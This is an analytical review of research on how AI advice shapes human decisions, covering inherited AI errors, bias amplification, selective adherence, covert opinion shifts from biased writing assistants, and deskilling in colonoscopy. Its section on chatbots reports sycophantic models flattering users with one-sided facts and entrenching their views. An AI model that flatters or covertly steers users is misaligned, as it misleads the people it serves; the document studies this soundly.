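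These students were in their first or third year, and no medical knowledge could help them diagnose an invented disease. The study shows that choosing a medical career does not protect people from the effect, but it does not show whether clinical expertise would. An experienced pathologist has seen thousands of real samples and may keep using a familiar threshold after an afternoon with a program that uses a different one.

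*Warning people about the risk of AI error* also found the effect in people who received no warning about AI errors, using an AI that was wrong about 60/40 samples instead of 40/60 ones. In one experiment, these people misclassified 35 per cent of the 60/40 samples with the AI and 24 per cent afterwards, compared with 4 and 6 per cent in a group without it. A visual oddity of the 40/60 samples is therefore unlikely to have caused the original result.

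But all these experiments use the same task, and Vicente is an author of every one. The closest to an independent replication is *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, in which a different team found that people's judgements of faces became more biased as they worked with a biased AI. An independent team could learn more by choosing a different task than by repeating Vicente's. If the task had several relevant features, for instance, people might not be able to work out the AI's rule.

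### A nurse who could predict the model

There is one case from a real clinic, which Kwong and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2024. It happened at SickKids, a children's hospital. The hospital's account, *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, centres on Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner who sees up to 100 children a month with hydronephrosis, a condition in which urine collects in the kidney, sometimes because of a blockage that needs surgery. Rickard judges from ultrasound images which children may have such a blockage. She also oversaw an AI model that predicted how severe each case was, and over time she found that she could guess its predictions.

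Over three years, the share of children Rickard sent for an invasive nuclear scan fell from 80 to 58 per cent. Kwong and colleagues attribute the change to her repeated exposure to the model and call it "induced belief revision".

The model was in a silent trial, in which researchers run a model on current patients without using its predictions in their care. *The silent trial*, a paper on the model's development, describes a first trial in late 2020 in which a separate research team recorded the predictions and the clinical team did not see them. This blinding is hard to maintain when the same person treats the patients and oversees the model. Rickard's team now recommends limiting clinicians' exposure to a model under test, especially when one person provides most of the care.

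If the explanation is right, a clinician can absorb a model's criteria by watching it work, without taking its advice on a patient. But one person's record over three years can't establish this. Rickard was also gaining experience during that time, and referral rates can change because different patients arrive or colleagues change their practice. SickKids also reports that clinicians can develop new intuitions from collecting and labelling the data for a model, which has little to do with the model's output.

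*Warning people about the risk of AI error* cites the case as a change in "a group of clinicians", which suggests broader evidence than the hospital's account supports. As the hospital describes it, the case is also not an example of bias inheritance. The hospital considers the change beneficial because it spared children an invasive test, though the benefit depends on whether the children who did need surgery still got their scans. Nobody took the model away to see whether Rickard's new habits would last. The case is useful mainly because it suggests that this kind of learning could happen over years of skilled work, whereas the experiments lasted minutes.

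### Is the influence long-term?

Vicente and Matute repeated their claim of long-term influence in a summary for their university's website, writing that biased information from an AI can have a "perdurable negative impact on human decisions". In their experiments, the effect probably had to last less than four minutes, while people worked through the 25 unaided samples. Those samples were about a quarter of the total, and sessions with the same number of samples as Experiment 2 took about 13 or 14 minutes in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, including the instructions and the final questions.

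None of these experiments tested people again on a later day. Vicente and colleagues call for a test "after an appropriate washout period". The effect might be gone by the next morning, or it might last for months, particularly if people keep using the wrong rule and nobody corrects them.

A short session with an AI can have effects that last for weeks. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Corbett and Tangen with 375 people who held strong misconceptions about psychology. Some discussed their misconception with an AI that tried to correct it, and others talked to an AI about something neutral. Two months later, those who had discussed their misconception still believed it less than the others believed theirs. However, that AI gave people reasons, and what it told them was true. Participants in the tissue experiments saw only a coloured label, which contradicted both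 the rule they had learned and the picture in front of them. It would be surprising if the label's effect lasted as long.

Keith Dreyer, chief science officer of the American College of Radiology's Data Science Institute, told Scientific American that "the premise is not consistent with medical imaging". Joseph Kvedar also doubted that the study had much relevance for physicians, but considered its design "almost flawless" as psychology. They could both be right. Because the disease was invented, nobody began with an opinion about where the threshold should be, which is ideal for detecting whether people can pick one up from an AI. For the same reason, the study can't show how easily an AI would displace a threshold that a doctor has used for years.

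Vicente and colleagues argue that an AI could mislead people more in real medicine than on this easy task, because the evidence is more complicated and the errors are harder to see. This is plausible for errors people make while using the AI. It is less clear that they would repeat more errors afterwards, because complexity also makes the AI's rule harder to learn. A doctor who accepts a program's wrong diagnoses but cannot tell what they have in common may not learn a consistent error to repeat.

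The lack of correction also matters. Participants never learned the right answer to a sample, so someone who had come to believe that 40/60 samples were positive had no new reason to change their mind. In a hospital, a biopsy or the course of the illness sometimes reveals a mistake, but people may not make good use of such evidence. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) reports that physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions in a simplified task where they decided whether to treat each patient and saw the outcome. The researchers did not tell the physicians whether the AI had been validated, and suspect that the physicians assumed it had. Outcomes are also ambiguous, since patients can recover after a wrong decision, so telling people the right diagnosis might work better.

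Cabitza and Vicente gave their medical students feedback, but then tested them on cases that depended on a hidden diagnostic sign. Their results therefore don't show whether feedback removes an error that people have picked up from an AI.

### A learned rule or slow attention?

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the errors in the unaided phase: people had learned a rule, or their attention was slow to return. They give two reasons to favour the learned rule. Errors from slow attention should fade, but in Experiment 3 people did no better on the last five 40/60 samples than on the first five. The bias also spread to the evenly split samples, which the AI had never labelled. A further reason is that former AI users were at least as accurate as the others on 60/40 samples. These are just as close to an even split as 40/60 samples, so it is hard to see how someone could be too distracted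 to judge one kind but not the other.

Slow recovery of attention is therefore a poor explanation on its own. It could still play a part if distracted people fall back on whichever answer they expect to be more common. People who had used an AI that called two-thirds of the samples positive would then answer "positive" and make mostly the AI's kind of error. Experiment 3's unaided phase had only 40 samples, so it may also have been too short for attention to recover.

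A better experiment would need an AI that encourages people to rely on it but makes no consistent mistake for them to learn. One group could use the original AI, which is wrong about every 40/60 sample. A second group would use an AI that makes as many errors but splits them equally between 40/60 and 60/40 samples, so that it doesn't make the disease look more common than it is. A third group would have no AI. Everyone would then classify a long series of samples without AI, with the share of dark cells varying in small steps from 30 to 70 per cent.

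If slow attention causes the errors, both groups of former AI users should make extra errors on either side of 50 per cent and then improve as the series goes on. If people have learned the AI's rule, only those who used the original AI should make extra errors. They would call samples with 42 or 47 per cent dark cells positive, judge samples above 50 per cent correctly, and still be doing so at the end of the series. With enough samples near 50 per cent, researchers could estimate each person's threshold and see whether everyone's had shifted a little or a few people's had shifted a lot.

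To find out whether the effect lasts, the researchers would need to retest the participants after a week or more. They should remind half of them of the original majority rule before the second test, because a bias that one sentence of instruction can remove is hardly entrenched.

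## Does AI advice strengthen prejudices and opinions people already hold?

Participants in the tissue-sample experiments had never heard of Lindsay Syndrome, so they could pick up the AI's error but had no existing bias for it to strengthen. People do already have views about who looks like a manager, which defendants are dangerous and whether the death penalty is right. An AI could strengthen these views by repeating them in exaggerated form. People could also strengthen their own views by accepting advice that fits what they already think and rejecting the rest.

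Researchers have found some evidence that AI advice strengthens both prejudices and existing opinions, though mostly over periods of a few minutes. But in many of their experiments, people moved towards whatever the AI favoured, which can weaken a prejudice as well as deepen it.

### From a slight bias to a larger one

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot of University College London studied how biases become exaggerated. They first had 50 people each look at 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second per group, and judge whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time.

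Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new groups of faces. It classified 65 per cent of them as more sad, so the bias had grown from 3 percentage points to 15. When they trained the same program on the correct answers, it was 96 per cent accurate and had almost no bias.

The program exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. Training rewards a program for predicting the answers it is given, and when the picture is a poor guide to the answer, the best strategy is to guess whichever answer is more common. Glickman and Sharot tested this by training the program on random labels, 53 per cent of which were "more sad". The pictures could not help it predict those labels, and it learned to answer "more sad" every time. When the labels were accurate except for a 3 per cent tilt towards "more sad", its bias stayed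 at 3 per cent. An AI that learns from inconsistent human decisions may therefore have a much larger bias than the people who made them.

In the last step, 50 new people judged 150 groups of faces alone and then 300 more with the program. For each of the 300, they gave their own answer, saw the program's and could then change their minds. They switched in about a third of the cases where it disagreed with them. The share of their first answers that were "more sad" also rose, from 51 per cent in the first block with the program to 61 per cent in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the program's, so they can't have been copying and had instead learned to lean the same way.

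This is good evidence that an AI can magnify a bias and pass it on, but weaker evidence that an AI deepens a bias someone already has. The bias came from a different group of people, and those in the last step had almost no bias before they encountered the AI. Working alone, they answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time.

Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but their experiment ran only one round, since they did not train a second AI on the last group's answers. Whether a second round would add more bias depends on how long the effect lasts. The last group's bias averaged about 6 points across its session with the AI, twice that of the first group. If people lost more than half of that bias before their answers were collected as training data, the next AI would learn from less biased data than the first one did. This might well happen, because people who did the task alone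 tended to correct their bias with practice. The first group answered "more sad" 57 per cent of the time in its first block and 52 per cent in the rest.

### Is a human partner any different?

To compare AI with human influence, Glickman and Sharot replaced the program with people, who studied 100 of the first group's answers and then judged new faces. They answered "more sad" 55 per cent of the time, roughly reproducing the first group's bias without exaggerating it. Another 50 people then saw their answers. Glickman and Sharot also misled two other groups about whether they were dealing with an AI or a person.

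| Where the answers came from | What participants believed | Participants' own "more sad" answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | Rose from 50.7% to 61.4% |
| AI | Person | Rose from 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | AI | Rose from 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | People | No significant change (average 51.5%) |

The AI had more influence partly because its answers were more biased and partly because participants knew it was an AI. They may have assumed that a program trained for the task would do it better than they could, in which case learning from it was reasonable. The first two rows are the fairer comparison of an AI with an equally biased person, because the answers in both came from the same program. Believing that the answers came from an AI roughly doubled the change. The first and last rows can't be used for this comparison because the human answers were much less biased.

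### Dots and financial managers

Glickman and Sharot also had 120 people estimate what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was going from left to right. One simulated AI overstated the figure by 25 percentage points on average. Before seeing any AI, people overstated it by 0.6 points in their own estimates. While working with this AI, they overstated it by 2.7 points, a rise of about 2 points, or less than a tenth of the AI's bias. In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with this AI for five blocks, and their bias averaged 5 points and grew from block to block.

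Another AI in the same experiment always gave the right percentage. With it, people's average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points, and in a longer follow-up it fell by 3.6 points. The improvement is unsurprising because the AI gave them the correct answers, but it means that people can unlearn an error in the same way as they pick one up. People thought the accurate AI had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally.

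The most relevant of these experiments concerns a social stereotype. When Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, for photos of a financial manager, 85 per cent of the results showed White men. They then showed participants six faces at a time (one man and one woman from each of three groups, White, Asian and Black) and asked who was most likely to be a financial manager. Participants answered before and after seeing some of the generated images, three at a time for 1.5 seconds.

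Before seeing the images, participants chose the White man 32 per cent of the time, about twice as often as they would have by chance. Afterwards they chose him 38 per cent of the time. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns instead, the figure hardly changed (from 28 to 27 per cent). The right answer is hard to say, but only 44 per cent of financial managers in the United States are men, so a White woman would probably be a better guess there.

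Participants in this experiment were already biased before they saw the images, and their bias had grown by only 6 points when the researchers tested them again without the images. They knew that the images were supposed to show financial managers, so some may have treated them as information about the profession. The second test was also part of the same experiment, and Glickman and Sharot acknowledge that nobody knows whether the effect lasts.

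### Do people accept only the advice that suits them?

A fair AI could still strengthen a prejudice if people followed its advice only when it agreed with them. In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments on this pattern, which they call selective adherence. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance and evidence that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc interpret this as a lack of automation bias, although participants could have given too much weight to both the algorithm and the expert.

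In the second experiment, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Again, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference. The third experiment repeated the test with civil servants and found no such pattern, so the evidence for it comes from participants who were not officials. The third experiment took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

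*‘Just like I thought’* (2023) tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional judgement, and explaining the recommendations did not increase their trust. *‘Just like I thought’* points out that officers may therefore correct a faulty AI, but that a fair AI may also fail to correct a biased officer. This does not show that the advice made anyone more biased, because an officer who follows a recommendation to do what they would have done anyway has not changed their decision. They may become more confident in it, however, which would matter if they later met evidence against it.

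### Risk scores and race

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, measured how much an algorithm changed people's judgements of Black and White defendants. They asked 554 people online to read profiles of 25 real defendants each and estimate each defendant's chance of being arrested again or failing to appear in court if released before trial. Everyone saw the defendant's race, age, alleged offence and criminal record. Some also saw a risk score from a program that did not use race. Because both groups judged the same defendants, they could measure the score's influence much like the weight of advice in the pathology experiment, but using the average estimate of people who did not see the score in place of a first estimate.

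When the score was lower than people's unaided estimate, its influence was about 0.6 for defendants of both races. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for White ones. For example, if people without the score put a defendant's risk at 40 per cent and the score was 50, people with the score would settle on about 47 per cent for a Black defendant and 45 per cent for a White one.

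The paper reports this as a 25.9 per cent stronger influence, but the difference is only a point or two of estimated risk. On average, a higher score raised estimates by 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 for White ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Counting every estimate separately makes the evidence look stronger, but each participant made 25, so the estimates are not independent.

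People also went above the score for 30 per cent of Black defendants and 22 per cent of White ones. Green and Chen found that race did not significantly predict this once they accounted for other characteristics. People were reacting to things like previous arrests, which were more common among the Black defendants and which the program had already included in its score. A participant who did this was counting the same arrests twice, and the effect on the defendant would be the same whether or not the participant was hostile towards Black people.

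Still, the study does not show that the scores made people more prejudiced overall. When a score was lower than people's own estimates, it reduced those estimates by an average of 14 points for both Black and White defendants. Of the defendants who kept to the terms of their release, participants with scores wrongly rated 14.8 per cent as likely to break them, compared with 17.7 per cent for participants without scores. The program alone would have wrongly rated 10.1 per cent. Judgements of Black and White defendants improved by about the same amount, relative to the improvement that was possible.

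None of the participants was a judge, but Green and Chen also describe an analysis of Kentucky's courts after 2011, when the state required them to consider risk assessments in every pretrial release decision. The tool recommended immediate release without a money bond for 90 per cent of defendants. The actual rate rose only slightly, to 35 per cent, and then began to fall. The analysis found no effect on racial disparities. When judges override most of an algorithm's advice, it can do little to strengthen or weaken their biases.

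### Hiring advice that contradicts a stereotype

If people mainly accept advice that fits their prejudices, they should resist an AI with the opposite bias. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated hiring task with 528 people. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for interview. Two candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded rounds in which people chose him. In the remaining rounds, participants therefore chose either both White candidates and one of the other two, or one White candidate and both of the others.

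The table shows how often they picked both White candidates.

| AI's recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One White and one non-White candidate | 49% | 54% |
| Both White candidates only | 90% | 85% |
| Both non-White candidates only | 9% | 14% |

People followed the AI about as often when it contradicted the stereotype that White people have high-status jobs as when it confirmed it. They also closely followed recommendations that were less extreme. Participants' stated beliefs about race and status did not help predict their choices, and neither did their scores on an implicit association test, which times how quickly people pair racial groups with high or low status. People who said the recommendations were unimportant to them showed the opposite of selective adherence, since extreme advice in line with the stereotype changed their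 choices by only 4 percentage points on average, while extreme advice against it changed them by 49.

The 90 per cent figure is how often participants picked both White candidates, not the share of jobs that went to White people. Participants had to pick three candidates, so those who picked both White candidates also picked one of the other two. At a 90 per cent rate, each White candidate would get an interview about 95 per cent of the time and each non-White candidate about 55 per cent, which would be serious discrimination in a real company.

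The candidates were also so evenly matched that the AI may have worked as a tiebreaker. Participants had no strong evidence against its advice, and each saw its most extreme pattern only once, so they had little chance to notice the bias. A recruiter who saw the same pattern every day might notice it. In Green and Chen's experiment, participants could use each defendant's criminal record to justify going above the score. This may be one reason selective acceptance appeared there and not in the hiring task, though the tasks differ in too many ways to be sure.

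Wilson and colleagues describe AI bias as spreading to human decision-makers, which is true of the decisions people made while they could see the AI's advice. The round without AI always came first, so the experiment can't show whether people still favoured one group once the recommendations stopped. The data, which Wilson and colleagues have released, could provide some evidence of whether people's attitudes changed. The researchers randomly assigned each participant an AI that leaned with or against the stereotype, and about half of the participants took the association test after the hiring task. If biased advice strengthens stereotypes, those whose AI leaned with the stereotype should show stronger associations afterwards.

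### Writing assistants that lean one way

An AI can also influence opinions without giving any advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in the posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards.

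Most participants did not notice that the assistant was biased, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded", because people feel they are expressing their own thoughts with some help. By contrast, a person who accepts an AI's wrong label on a tissue sample knows that there is an AI answer to accept or reject.

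Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, found a similar effect in two further experiments with a total of 2,582 people. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). In a survey after the task, participants' attitudes had moved towards the AI's position, and most participants were unaware of its bias. Williams-Ceci said in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that telling people about the bias after they had finished writing did not reduce the change.

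These experiments are better evidence of an after-effect than the hiring and risk-score experiments, because people answered the survey after they had finished writing. But someone who has just written a post in favour of social media might say they like it only to be consistent, and feel differently the next day. A survey a week later would help to distinguish this from a lasting change of opinion.

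The results also do not show that AI entrenches existing opinions. An assistant that argues against the death penalty moves opponents of the death penalty further in the direction they already lean, but moves supporters towards the middle. An average shift towards the AI's position combines both effects, so researchers cannot tell whether opinions harden unless they know what each person thought beforehand and report the two groups separately.

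Naaman told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". A small effect on many people can indeed decide a close vote, but only if the change in opinion lasts until election day and affects how people vote. A survey taken straight after an essay task can't establish either. The leading assistants would also have to lean the same way. If they lean in different directions, they might do more to divide their users than to move the electorate as a whole.

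### Chatbots that agree with the user

A chatbot that flatters people, which researchers call sycophantic, tends to support whatever the user already believes. It is therefore more likely to entrench those beliefs than a writing assistant whose suggestions favor a particular view.

According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a 2026 study of such chatbots by Cheng and colleagues in *Science* found that flattering answers were common across the leading models. These answers could make people less willing to take responsibility in a personal conflict or try to repair it, while increasing their trust in the chatbot and their dependence on it. If someone half believes a quarrel was their sister's fault and a chatbot fully convinces them, it has strengthened a view they already held.

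Rathje and colleagues (2025) studied political opinions in three experiments with more than 3,000 people. After brief conversations with a flattering chatbot, people held more extreme opinions and were more certain of them. A chatbot that challenged their views had the opposite effect. Yet people preferred the flattering chatbot and thought it was unbiased, while they thought the challenging one was highly biased. The flattering chatbot seems to have made opinions more extreme and certain mainly by presenting one-sided facts. Its praise mostly made the conversation more enjoyable.

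That preference matters because people at home can return to a chatbot they like every day, whereas participants in an experiment stop when the researchers tell them to. Even if each conversation's effect faded within a day, the next conversation could renew it. Their opinions would then stay more extreme for as long as they used the chatbot, and might soften if they stopped.

Dohnány et al. extend this idea in a theory they call bidirectional belief amplification. They propose that a chatbot's tendencies and a user's biases can reinforce each other over long use, and that this may contribute to psychiatric illness in vulnerable people. This is a plausible account of how a harmful belief might grow, but it is theoretical. The experiments by Cheng, Rathje and their colleagues support the claim that chatbots can strengthen users' views, but they do not show a spiral in which each round makes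 the next one worse.

### How long do the changes last?

Few of these experiments measured anything after the AI had stopped, and those that did measured it soon afterwards.

| Experiment | Measured after the AI stopped? |
|---|---|
| Glickman and Sharot, faces and dots | No. People answered before seeing each AI answer, but kept working with the AI |
| Glickman and Sharot, generated images | Yes, in the same experiment |
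| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, teachers | No |
| Green and Chen, risk scores | No |
| Wilson and colleagues, hiring | No further hiring decisions, but about half took the association test afterwards |
| Jakesch and colleagues and Williams-Ceci and colleagues, writing | Yes, in a survey after writing |

Research on persuasion has followed people for much longer. In AI persuasion experiments, people usually talk with an AI that tries to change their minds. Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human-written content.

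Costello and colleagues (2024) asked more than 2,000 people who believed a conspiracy theory to explain why. GPT-4 then argued with them about the specific evidence they had given. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. In Corbett and Tangen's experiment, an AI's corrections of misconceptions about psychology also had an effect after two months.

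Changes in political opinion seem to fade more than changes in conspiracy beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for assigned positions on political issues with nearly 77,000 adults in Britain. Among participants they contacted again a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained. Conspiracy believers may have kept more of the change because the AI had addressed their specific reasons for believing, or because people keep hearing new arguments about politics. The experiments differed too much to show which explanation is right.

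AI conversations can therefore change beliefs for weeks or months, and not necessarily for the better. Costello's AI argued against false beliefs, but Hackenburg's models argued for whichever position researchers assigned, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A chatbot that flatters its user with one-sided facts might have a similarly lasting effect, because it also gives people reasons they can remember and repeat.

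It is less clear that the effects of other kinds of biased advice would last as long. People in the persuasion experiments read arguments and could answer them. Participants in the hiring task saw which candidates the AI preferred, and those in the image experiment saw faces for a second and a half, but neither group received an argument. Seeing the same pattern every day for a year might still change their habits, but the persuasion follow-ups are poor evidence for that because they measured what people remembered of a single conversation.

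## Do professionals lose skill after working with an aid?

Some do, and whether they do seems to depend on how much of the task the aid takes over and whether they keep practising that part themselves. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, cites a survey in which 77 per cent of US physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI, and reports that such losses are starting to happen in medicine. The best-known evidence comes from Polish doctors, who became less likely to find bowel growths when working without AI after they had begun using it on other days. Studies in Japan and Norway found no such decline.

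In the experiments on hiring and opinions, the AI gave slanted advice. In the studies of skill loss, the AI is generally helpful, and researchers want to know whether people who have used it can still do the work without it.

### What a detection rate measures

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the patient's large bowel to look for polyps, which are growths on the lining. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. An AI aid analyses the video as the doctor works and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor still steers the camera and decides whether the box contains a polyp.

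The usual measure of a doctor's performance is

adenoma detection rate = colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma / all colonoscopies

Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to die of bowel cancer later. The measure is crude, because a doctor who finds one adenoma and overlooks four others gets full credit. It also depends on the patients:

adenoma detection rate = share of patients who have an adenoma × share of those patients in whom the doctor finds one

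A doctor's adenoma detection rate can fall because the doctor has become less skilled or because fewer patients have adenomas, and the rate alone can't show which has happened. Suppose 40 per cent of patients have an adenoma and the doctor's detection rate is 28.4 per cent. The doctor is finding an adenoma in 71 per cent of the patients who have one. If the rate drops to 22.4 per cent, the doctor may now be finding one in only 56 per cent of them, or the doctor may be as good as ever and only 31.5 per cent of the new patients have an adenoma.

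### The fall in Poland

The figures in that example come from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres introduced AI near the end of 2021 for a trial in which it switched on automatically on some dates and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after. The 19 endoscopists averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

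Their detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

But the patients may have differed in other ways. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through the study. This let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with AI. Budzyń and colleagues name this as a possible source of error. They also didn't know why 37 per cent of the patients in the unaided group were having a colonoscopy, which makes it hard to adjust for the change.

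Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the paper doesn't make clear whether all the unaided patients in the second period were randomly assigned to that group. The paper also doesn't report how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they search for polyps. Doctors who search faster will find fewer polyps even if they have lost no skill.

The results from days with AI are also puzzling. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients when the AI was on. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about a fifth, which would have lifted the first period's 28.4 per cent to about 34 per cent. Detection therefore seems to have been low both with and without the AI, although the difference between 25.3 and 28.4 per cent could be due to chance. If doctors had merely come to depend on the AI,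 they should have done well when they had it. Perhaps fewer of the new patients had adenomas, or the doctors had begun to search less carefully whether the AI was on or off.

The fall in detection was also uneven. Among the five women endoscopists, detection dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent. Among the 14 men it dropped from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a change that could easily be chance. Rates also fell furthest at the two centres where they were initially highest. Budzyń and colleagues point out that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually high scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Their main statistical model allowed for differences in doctors' starting levels but not in their responses to the AI, so it probably overstates the certainty of the average effect.

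If the fall is real, lost practice is an unlikely cause. In the second period, the doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, and it would be surprising if a skill built up over 28 years faded in three months while they were using it that often. A change in attention is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who use AI become less focused and feel less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes moved less over colonoscopy video when AI was marking polyps. Doctors who are used to waiting for the AI to mark a polyp might keep waiting when the AI is off.

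Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal with the same title as the study, interpret the findings more favourably, as what they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and put their attention elsewhere. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing every fold of the bowel. They write that the Polish study shows this "is already happening". But Budzyń and colleagues did not measure what the doctors attended to, and found no improvement that would suggest the doctors were using their attention better.

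In their published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their work "hypothesis-generating" and ask for trials that could establish whether the effect is real. They also say the fall happened "once AI was withdrawn", which is misleading because the centres kept using AI on other days throughout the second period.

### Three years in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre had installed AI in half its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers then matched patients with similar characteristics, leaving 2,356 in each group.

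They tracked detection with a running total (a cumulative sum). In a simple version, a doctor with a target rate of 25 per cent gains 0.75 points for each patient in whom they find an adenoma and loses 0.25 for each patient in whom they don't. Finding adenomas in 30 of 100 patients would give a total of +5. If the doctor's detection rate then fell below the target, the total would start to fall.

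In colonoscopies without AI, doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25 per cent improved over the three years, while those who started below 25 per cent showed no significant change. The first group's improvement is somewhat more impressive than it looks, because regression to the mean should have lowered their scores.

An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), called this the "first robust evidence" that long-term use of such AI does not deskill endoscopists. It also noted that the study covered a single centre, excluded beginners and had developers of the AI on its team. In comparing the study with the Polish one, the editorial wrongly says that detection in Poland fell especially among less experienced endoscopists. All 19 endoscopists in the Polish study were highly experienced.

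Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted a more worrying result in the Japanese data, where doctors found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer in the group without AI. Henry and East suggested that the AI might distract doctors from dangerous growths with trivial ones.

Okumura and colleagues answered in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the numbers were small. They also argued that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, too large for AI to make much difference to whether doctors saw them. They thought it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in some way that the matching did not account for.

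The counts in the reply suggest another reason for caution:

| Finding | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| High-grade adenomas | 72 (3.0%) | 79 (4.6%) |
| Invasive cancers | 16 (0.7%) | 31 (1.8%) |

With 2,356 patients in each group, 79 high-grade adenomas would be 3.4 per cent, not 4.6, so the percentages are probably shares of all the growths doctors found. If so, AI would lower them just by helping doctors find more small adenomas, even if it caused no one to miss a cancer. Counted per patient, high-grade adenomas were almost equally common in the two groups. The gap in cancers remains, but a split as uneven as 31 to 16 would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time. That is much weaker evidence than the p-value of 0.001 that both sides quote would suggest.

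This dispute is about how well doctors perform with the AI on, but it also affects the evidence on deskilling. If patients with more serious disease ended up in the rooms without AI, they would have raised the unaided detection rate. That could hide a decline over the three years only if the imbalance grew, which seems unlikely.

### Taking the AI away in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), thirteen endoscopists at three clinics worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. They aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Six of them had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Pedersen and colleagues measured the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.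 Norway's national registry uses this measure because it doesn't require laboratory results.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Part of the rise in their detection rate remained afterwards, but mostly because the split of colonoscopies among them had changed. In the last phase, three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies, and all three had below-average detection rates. If each doctor had done the same share as in the first phase, the final rate would have been about 30 per cent. When Pedersen and colleagues allowed for which doctor did each procedure, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same after the AI as before it (odds ratio 1.03).

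For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so the study found no significant fall in the detection rate. But the interval doesn't rule out a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The initial rate of 28.3 per cent is equivalent to odds of 0.395, and multiplying these by 0.76, the lower end of the interval, gives odds of 0.30, or a rate of about 23 per cent.

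The individual doctors' results were also inconsistent. Three of the experienced endoscopists found polyps less often after using AI and three found them more often. Among the inexperienced endoscopists, three did worse, two did better and two stayed about the same.

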